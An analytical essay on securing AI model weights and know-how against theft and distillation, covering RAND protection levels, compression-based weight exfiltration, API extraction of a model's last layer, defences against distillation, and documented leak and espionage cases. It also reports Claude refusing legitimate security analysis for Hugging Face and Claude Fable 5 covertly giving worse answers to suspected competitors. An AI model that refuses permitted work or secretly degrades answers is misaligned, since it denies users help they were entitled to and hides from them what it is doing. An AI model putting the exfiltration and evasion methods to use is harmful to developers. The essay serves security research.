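*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method from weights to the techniques used to build models. It identifies 44 ways these techniques could get out and defines five matching levels of protection. A developer might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques.

The knowledge is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year that multiplies the effect of a developer's chips by

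2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

Stealing a year of such improvements would help a rival about as much as nearly tripling its computing power. Few laboratories are a year behind in everything, so most would gain less.

Limiting how much data can leave does not protect techniques the way it protects weights, because techniques are much smaller. An important one may take a few lines of code, as Thiergart points out, or a sentence or two in conversation. A device that lets out 10 gigabytes a day would let a 10-kilobyte description through a million times. Know-how is also spread across laptops, documents, chat messages, and the memories of people who may soon join a competitor.

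The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff or procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. An employee can also leak a method unintentionally, in a conference talk or over dinner.

The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know all of anything important. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of data and a programme against insider threats, which a normal company could probably manage. At levels 4 and 5, developers might have to restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, move them into shielded rooms and vet them to government standards. That would slow research, because people solve problems faster when they can discuss them, and the developer could lose its lead as a result.

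Brundage expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much. This worries him less than it otherwise would, because the secrets are useful only to people who have chips and can use the secrets to produce better weights or make better use of existing weights. Secrecy about methods would therefore be a poor long-term way for a small elite to keep control. Controlling chips would do more to hold back rivals who had learned the methods.

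### Whether states can be kept out

RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether security measures could stop the most capable attackers. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Brundage calls the pessimists "security doomers" but accepts several of their arguments. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once, and that a developer a few months ahead of its competitors can't accept measures that halve its speed or drive researchers to a rival. He also agrees that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign citizens American laboratories rely on. He nevertheless thinks developers can protect the weights of their most important models if they stop trying to protect everything equally.

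His best historical example is nuclear weapons. Governments have kept them safe from theft for decades while keeping them ready for use, at a cost of billions of dollars. He proposes a similar standard for AI, under which stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. Governments could help by paying for research and sharing the results, so each company doesn't have to solve the same problems alone.

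This is a more realistic goal than making theft impossible, but it may not fully account for an advantage that states have. RAND notes that a large intelligence agency already has most of its tools and access, so one more operation costs far less than building the capability. A country that can't buy enough chips for training may also be unable to recreate the model at any price, so it would have reason to attempt even an expensive theft, provided it has enough chips to run the model.

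Thiergart is less optimistic about the practicalities. In 2025 she thought that the secrecy rules typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much and that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centres. She was also unsure whether developers could run models for users at all under SL5. The 2026 draft partly resolves this by providing for use inside the laboratory but not public use.

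Another risk is that companies will adopt only the convenient measures on the list, such as buying better software. It is much harder to disconnect a network, replace suppliers or leave an urgent fault unfixed because the repair would break isolation, and RAND's method implies that omitting some measures can make the rest ineffective. Brundage is probably right that determined developers can make weights very hard to steal, but so far his case is strongest for a few models with limited use and much weaker for a model that a company sells to millions of people from many data centres.

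### Protection for a monopolist

Measures that keep out a hostile state also protect the developer's income, though perhaps less than one might expect. A competitor that openly sold a stolen model in the United States would invite lawsuits and probably prosecution. Developers are more likely to lose customers to rivals that distil their models or build similar ones independently, which a weight enclave doesn't prevent. Theft would be a greater threat to income if the thief published the weights for anyone to use. Protection at SL4 and SL5 mainly keeps models from foreign governments, so it probably adds more to military and political advantage than to profits.

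Reaching SL5 could also change who holds power inside the country. It is expensive enough to favour the largest developers, and it probably requires government help. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. *AI Security Priorities* suggests shared funding, guaranteed government purchases or shared infrastructure. These measures might well be worthwhile, but they would subsidise companies that are already ahead and give the officials who vet staff and pay for buildings power over the companies' owners.

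Compartmentalization also creates a political risk, because when fewer people understand a whole project, fewer can notice someone building a secret loyalty into a model. But requiring two people to approve any sensitive change makes it harder for one executive to act alone. Strict security can help or hinder a plot, depending on who chooses the approvers and whether any of them answers to someone outside the company.

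### Security and racing

Better security could also make countries more eager to race. Winning or losing has little lasting effect if rivals can soon steal whatever the winner builds, but it matters much more once the weights are safe.

Suppose that having the best AI alone is worth 100 to a country, sharing it with a rival is worth 50, and going without is worth nothing. Let p be the chance that the loser steals the winner's model. On average the winner gets 100 − 50p and the loser gets 50p, so

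advantage of winning = (100 − 50p) − 50p = 100 × (1 − p)

Winning is worth 10 more than losing if security is weak and the chance of theft is 90%, but 90 more if security is strong and the chance is 10%. If skipping safety work raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the country gains 2 from skipping it under weak security and 18 under strong security. A country that valued the safety work at 10 would therefore do it under weak security but skip it under strong security.

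Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, starts from the same observation but worries about the opposite case. Harjas argues that America has no good reason to hurry to build an automated AI researcher as long as a foreign state can steal it, because the theft would erase the lead the labs need to spend time on safety. The labs should therefore, in Harjas's view, stop advancing the frontier until they are secure against states.

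These arguments are compatible. Weak security removes a reason to race, but governments and companies may race anyway because they misjudge the risk of theft or want to be first for its own sake. Strong security lets a leader with a big advantage slow down, but it makes winning matter more when the contest is close. It might also lead a rival to sabotage a model it can no longer steal. Thiergart expects this danger to grow as AI begins to automate AI research.

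The worked example also leaves out every way of catching up except theft. If the loser could build or distil a comparable model within a few months, keeping the weights safe would raise the value of winning only slightly. Better security would then do little to encourage a race or protect a monopoly.

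## Experiments on copying models and preventing it

Researchers can test some of these methods of catching up directly. They can compress a weights file and measure how much the model's performance drops, query a commercial model to see which weights its answers reveal, or train a student model on a teacher model's answers with and without a defence. Nearly all of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones a state would want to steal.

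### How far a weights file shrinks

A thief who faces a cap on outgoing data would want to shrink the weights file first. Developers who compress a model need the smaller version to run quickly and well, but a thief can accept a file that barely works on arrival and repair it by retraining. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) did this to two small open models and then tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

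| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of file | Exam score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 1/5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 1/7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 1/11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model kept almost all of its ability after being compressed 14-fold and then retrained on a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what its developer had used for pre-training. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed file. The larger model lost much more of its ability, but it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, so the two results aren't comparable.

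Brown and colleagues also suggest that thieves could compress some models 100-fold. They base that figure on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and did not test what the compressed model could do. Reductions measured from 16 bits also overstate the gain for models already stored at 4 bits, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 would shrink K3 by a factor of 3.5, to about 0.4 terabytes. If this compression harmed K3 no more than it harmed the small model, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would delay a thief by 40 days instead of 140.

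Brown and colleagues calculated transfer times for a thief who has already broken into the server, reached unencrypted weights, and now hides pieces of them in the model's ordinary answers. Under their most generous assumptions, transferring a model of 1.8 trillion parameters that sends out only text would take about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with it. If every user also received an image a day, the transfer would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

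The calculation assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so a thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes. For the text-only model, compression raises this chance from about 0.2% to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the thief would succeed only 15% of the time even with compression. The calculation also assumes a 32-fold reduction, slightly more than the harshest setting in the table.

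The same study tested three defences. Retraining a model to make its weights harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%, a small increase compared with a 14-fold reduction. Another defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can reverse much of this mathematically. The researchers easily recovered one layer but found it much harder to make a whole model work again.

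They had the most success with a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it in full after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. This was a weak test, because repairing a compressed copy took up to 800 times as much text and they did not deliberately try to remove the watermark. A watermark can't stop a theft. It could help a developer sue a company that sold a stolen model, but it would be much less useful against an army that ran one in secret.

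### Recovering weights from a model's answers

A customer without access to a model's weights may still be able to work out a small part of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. There may be 100,000 of these scores, but the model computes them from a much shorter list of internal numbers, 1,024 of them in ada's case. The scores for different questions therefore follow a common pattern. With enough of them, the researchers could work out the length of the internal list, which engineers call the model's width, and the layer of weights that turns the list into scores. (They got the layer in a scrambled form, because the answers can't reveal exactly how the model arranges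 its internal numbers.)

They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the model's last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, but did not attempt it.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model that the researchers used as a check, it contains about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096) of roughly 7 billion weights, or about 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

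Google and OpenAI, which had permitted the attack on its models, both changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Such changes can remove options that honest developers use, for example to make a model favour or avoid certain words. Most customers probably never noticed, because they only want the model's text. Distillation also requires only that text, so these changes don't prevent it.

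### How much ability a student picks up

In 2023 many people in the technology industry thought distillation had nearly erased the lead of closed models, because cheap imitations of ChatGPT seemed about as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of data. About 70 paid raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, judged some 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

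However, the imitations did no better than the models they started from on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes did worse. One student model answered a technical question with ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the content was completely wrong. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but adding more examples did not. Narrow imitation worked much better. A student model trained on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind.

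Since then, base models have improved, and student models have begun to learn from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites an experiment in which a base model trained on only tens of thousands of traces outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

A thousand examples seem to help mainly a student that already has most of the ability. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained two students on reasoning about the same 1,000 questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 82.3% to 88.7%, almost as high as the 89.0% it reached with the researchers' usual question set. The 0.5-billion-parameter student stayed at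 about 35%, although the usual set had raised it to 45%.

Small students can also remain far behind their teacher. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained a student with 3 billion parameters on the reasoning of a teacher with 7 billion. The teacher solved 87% of GSM8K and the student solved 57%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the teacher solved 62% and the student 15%.

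A more advanced teacher can produce a worse student. When Javaheri and colleagues replaced their usual teacher with a newer model, Qwen3-14B, their 7-billion-parameter student's score across three maths tests fell from 70% to 54%. Students may learn less well from a teacher far above their level. The tests also limited the length of answers, which may have cut off the student's reasoning.

A capable copier, though, would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. The model attempts many questions with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods, and their combination, on the same three maths tests.

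| Student | At the start | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Distillation let the student models solve more problems when they had many tries, and reinforcement learning then made them more likely to succeed on the first try. Copying a teacher before reinforcement learning added only half a point for the two Qwen models, but six or seven points for the other two, which were much weaker at maths.

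If larger models behave similarly, a closed developer that stopped all distillation would still face rivals who could gain much of the same ability through reinforcement learning, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Those rivals would need more chips, because reinforcement learning takes far more computing than distillation.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and give customers a summary with the final answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They used a weak model to rebuild approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the rebuilt reasoning. For Claude and GPT, they also trained a student model on the full hidden reasoning, which they obtained through a flaw they reported to the companies.

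After reinforcement learning, students trained on the rebuilt reasoning did about as well on the harder maths tests as those trained on the original. In a control experiment, a student gained nothing from the weak model's own reasoning, produced without the summaries, so the useful information came from the summaries. However, when the researchers put students of an open teacher through a second round of training, those trained on full reasoning did slightly better, which suggests the summaries gave some protection.

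Anthropic got better results in its own tests. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's document, Anthropic trained base models (the "students") on transcripts of real use and measured how much they improved. Summarising both a model's reasoning and the comments it writes between steps of a task clearly reduced what the students learned about coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. Javaheri and colleagues object that Anthropic tested the students straight after distillation, without the further training that a serious rival would probably do.

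### Spoiling the reasoning

A developer could instead show the reasoning but make it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method, which slightly shifts the teacher's choice of tokens towards plausible ones that would teach an imitator less, as estimated using a smaller stand-in model. Allouah and colleagues propose product of experts, a method that needs less computation. It blends the teacher's predictions with a smaller model's, so the teacher tends to avoid tokens that only a stronger model would choose.

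The researchers tested both methods against an ordinary student model, which learns from all examples equally, and a selective one, which gives more weight to the examples that help it most.

| Test and defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
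| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

Antidistillation sampling appears to work well against the ordinary student, but it is a poor tradeoff against the selective one on GSM8K. It lowers accuracy by about five points for both honest users and the copier, and generating the answers takes nearly three times as long.

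Users may also get worse explanations. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a defended model that answered an English question correctly but reasoned partly in another language. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that such oddities also help the copier, who can spot the spoiled examples and discard them. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds that earlier methods tend to make answers less accurate and less natural as their protection gets stronger. All three papers propose gentler methods. These may reduce the harm to users, but Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier test of a distillation defence that included reinforcement learning afterwards.

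The paper's test of antidistillation sampling is weaker evidence against the defence than its title suggests. A half-billion-parameter student model scored 30.7% when trained on moderately spoiled reasoning and 38.0% when trained on clean reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 41.3% and 40.6%, respectively. But the same student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning and no teacher, so the teacher's reasoning added almost nothing for the defence to protect.

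With a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, clean distillation raised the score after reinforcement learning from 24.3% to 27.9%. Students that learned from spoiled reasoning scored about 22%, lower than with no distillation. The defence worked in that case, but even its light version reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth. Few companies could sell a model weakened this way while competitors sold undamaged ones.

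Whether a defence is judged to work also depends on the copier's assumed budget. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a copier recovered most of the loss from the milder defence settings by sending more questions.

### Other costs to honest users

Developers can leave most answers unchanged and refuse dangerous subjects entirely. Refusing protects an ability better than giving a summary does, because the copier gets nothing to learn from. But it also blocks legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when Claude would not help it analyse an attack on its systems.

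Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic notes that a distiller's prompt can seem harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. This monitoring reduces ordinary customers' privacy, because the developer has to keep records of what they ask. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to catch hacking and weapons research, even though some customers had chosen to have nothing stored.

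A more troubling measure is to give some users worse help without telling them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 would do this to people it suspected of building competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could see Anthropic's measures against distillation, but this one was hidden, so a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the company decided that she was a competitor.

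### Larger models and stronger attackers

The largest student model that Javaheri and colleagues trained themselves with reinforcement learning had 3 billion parameters, and they used four chips at a time. Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many parameters. These experiments don't show whether copying gets easier or harder over that range. Brown and colleagues found that compression distorted the weights of larger models less, which is a bad sign for developers, but they had no exam scores to show that the largest compressed models still worked.

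A defence that holds against a small student gives little assurance against a state, which would also have options that the experiments exclude. The selective student in *The Distillation Game* could only reweight answers it already had, so the paper treats the student's score as a lower bound on what leaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs and how much computing power the copier has. A government could pay for far more of both than a university can, and could combine distillation with stolen code or recruited engineers.

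Other assumptions make copying look easier than it is. The compression study assumes that the break-in has already succeeded, though that may be the hardest part. Many distillation experiments use open teachers that answer every question, whereas a real distiller has to keep finding accounts that the developer hasn't banned. Most of the tests also use maths problems, whose answers a computer can check. It is still unclear whether a student could learn to run a long research project from a teacher's summaries.

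Public experiments will probably remain weakest for the models that matter most. Javaheri and colleagues did not test the companies' strongest models, partly because they lacked the computing power and partly for safety reasons. A government that had run the same test successfully would have little reason to publish the results.

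## The record of leaks, theft and large-scale imitation

Most of the complete models known to have escaped their owners left through somebody who had permission to hold the file.

### Weights that got out

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users share with one another without a central server. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

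The largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training it had taken about a million hours of chip time, but anyone with enough disk space could now download it for free. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links but couldn't withdraw the torrent. Soon after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released the first version of llama.cpp, which ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. Meta lost control over who used LLaMA but probably lost little income, because it wasn't selling access. That July it released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for free under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

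In January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed, to about 5 bits per parameter in its best version, and watermarked, but neither feature limited its spread. Users converted it back to a 16-bit format and blended it with other models.

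Mistral left the file online, and Mensch only suggested that the uploader might credit the company. He had little reason to worry, since Mistral had better models by then and released one of them, Mistral Large, as a closed model a month later. RAND counts machines on customers' premises among the settings where weights need protection. This leak is a good example of why, because a developer can vet its own staff but has much less say over whom its customers employ.

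In October 2022, an outsider broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and stole model weights. The company's image models were soon circulating as a torrent. NovelAI had adapted them from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thief gained the company's improvements but not a frontier system. No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights.

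### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them into one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, which made him appear to be at work.

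He began uploading files in 2022, and Google caught him only in late 2023, around the time it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The files were so small that limits on outgoing data would have done little to stop him.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that federal judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage on 20 August but upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

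Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's Chinese company, Zhisuan, documents about replicating Google's platform for China's needs, and his application to a Chinese government talent programme. According to Business Today (2026), Chhabria found that this evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026) puts it at $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to the case, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google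 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

If the documents reached other people, the damage is permanent, because nobody can make them forget a design. The extent of the damage is harder to judge. The surviving convictions establish that Ding took the documents, but not that anyone built a supercomputer from them. A rival with the plans would still need a manufacturer able to make the chips and engineers to get the whole system working.

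### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company then installed a camera, which filmed engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

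OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in that room could still have picked up valuable know-how. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports the allegation that the device worked for several days and encrypted its recordings. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones.

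The criminal charge is much narrower than the publicity around it. Alfozan faces a single count of intercepting oral communications, punishable by up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. The complaint does not state what he meant to do with any recordings. Prosecutors have stressed his ties to Saudi Arabia, mainly as evidence that he might flee. They say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked the tickets. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the defence's answer that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

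Alex Tse, the judge who granted bail on 24 November, was not persuaded by the espionage theory and said there was "no spy story" for the moment, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that this presumes their investigation is over, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports, citing CNBC. More evidence may well emerge, but so far the case is better evidence of weak physical security around OpenAI's executives than of a foreign state stealing AI secrets. The complaint says that on about six occasions in September Alfozan was near a room he had no authority to enter, and the room had no camera.

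### Break-ins from outside

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told their staff but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only because insiders told the Times.

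OpenAI was more open about an unsuccessful attack. In October 2024 it disclosed that hackers with suspected links to China had sent its employees phishing emails, which try to trick people into running malicious software or giving up a password. Fortune (2024) noted that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks, and attributes the allegations to smear campaigns.

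The most detailed account of an intrusion comes from Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools and wanted the publicity. In October 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through flaws in another company's commercial software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

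凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, says the agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and basic account records. The agents did not reach weights, code, or customers' conversations with Claude.

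Anthropic also says the 12-hour figure gives the wrong impression, because Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. It says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

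Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter. Cathedral's customers are governments and businesses worried about this kind of attack, while Anthropic needs its own customers to trust it. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, points out the start-up's connection with DOGE, the government cost-cutting office that Musk once led. Musk's xAI competes with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, offers a more useful judgement. He read the report at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was real and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

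The intrusion is mildly reassuring about the security of model weights but rather worrying about the security of know-how. Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attack, and its business systems evidently did not give direct access to the models. But researchers had discussed those models in a chat program that the agents could read. Anthropic could close the route and found no sign that anyone else had used it, but a hostile intruder would have kept whatever it had read.

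### What the American agencies allege

The largest claims concern imitation through distillation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' work. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but do not say that it ordered it.

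American developers restrict access from China, so much of the alleged effort goes into disguising requests. Some requests go directly to a developer's API. Others pass through cloud providers, resellers whose systems strip out information about the customer, or grey-market relays known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies say the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of engineers. If a developer blocks one path, software automatically switches to another. The companies allegedly also check the quality of the answers to find out whether the developer has started deliberately making them worse.

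The agencies list different aims for each company:

| Company | Alleged sources | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agent functions |
| Moonshot | Mostly Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image creation |
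| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT models | Coding and agent functions for its Step 4 model |

Z.ai, according to the agencies, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

Volumes like these are cheap to buy. Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was $15 per million tokens, so ten billion tokens would have cost

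10,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $150,000

This weakens the agencies' criticism that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At list prices, ten billion tokens would have added less than 3% to the total. The criticism is fairer if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to develop the same abilities without a teacher model, which could be much more. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

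Some of the conduct on the list is not distillation. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's terms, but programmers everywhere use the tool this way, and doing so does not by itself put Claude's answers into a training set. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a licence that lets people build on them.

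### Dates that don't fit

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The agencies say it drew data from 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". At least eight of the 12 were publicly released after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give for the campaign, late 2024 to mid-2025.

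The agencies may have used the models' names loosely. DeepSeek published an updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 until December, so it could have used GPT-5 to train a later V3, but not the first. But the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", and the early versions were the ones that alarmed American investors and officials. Of the GPT models on the list, DeepSeek could have used only the older ones to train those versions.

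MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro. Again, a later version of M2 might explain this.

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 could be true, but the timing is tight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the American government then kept it from foreign users for about two weeks, and Moonshot launched K3 in July. That left too little time for Fable's answers to shape more than the last stages of training. They might still have mattered, since a capable model can learn something from a thousand good examples, but K3's basic abilities would have had to come from elsewhere.

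These errors suggest that somebody compiled the lists carelessly, perhaps by merging records of which models a company had ever queried with a separate judgement about what it had trained. They don't show that the companies were innocent. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a company used a model's answers in training than whether it had access to the model.

### Evidence and replies

In their summary and company entries, the agencies state conclusions without providing account records, sample prompts or model comparisons that an outsider could check. The only source they cite for the claims about DeepSeek is DeepSeek's own technical report. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold evidence, and publishing the signs that exposed one distiller would help the next one avoid leaving them. Still, readers have to trust the agencies on the central claims, even though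 the agencies have just made mistakes about dates.

Anthropic had given more detail when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in 2026. It alleged 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which is well within what one busy programmer might send. Anthropic therefore had to look for coordination between accounts, and an innocent heavy user might worry about being mistaken for part of a campaign.

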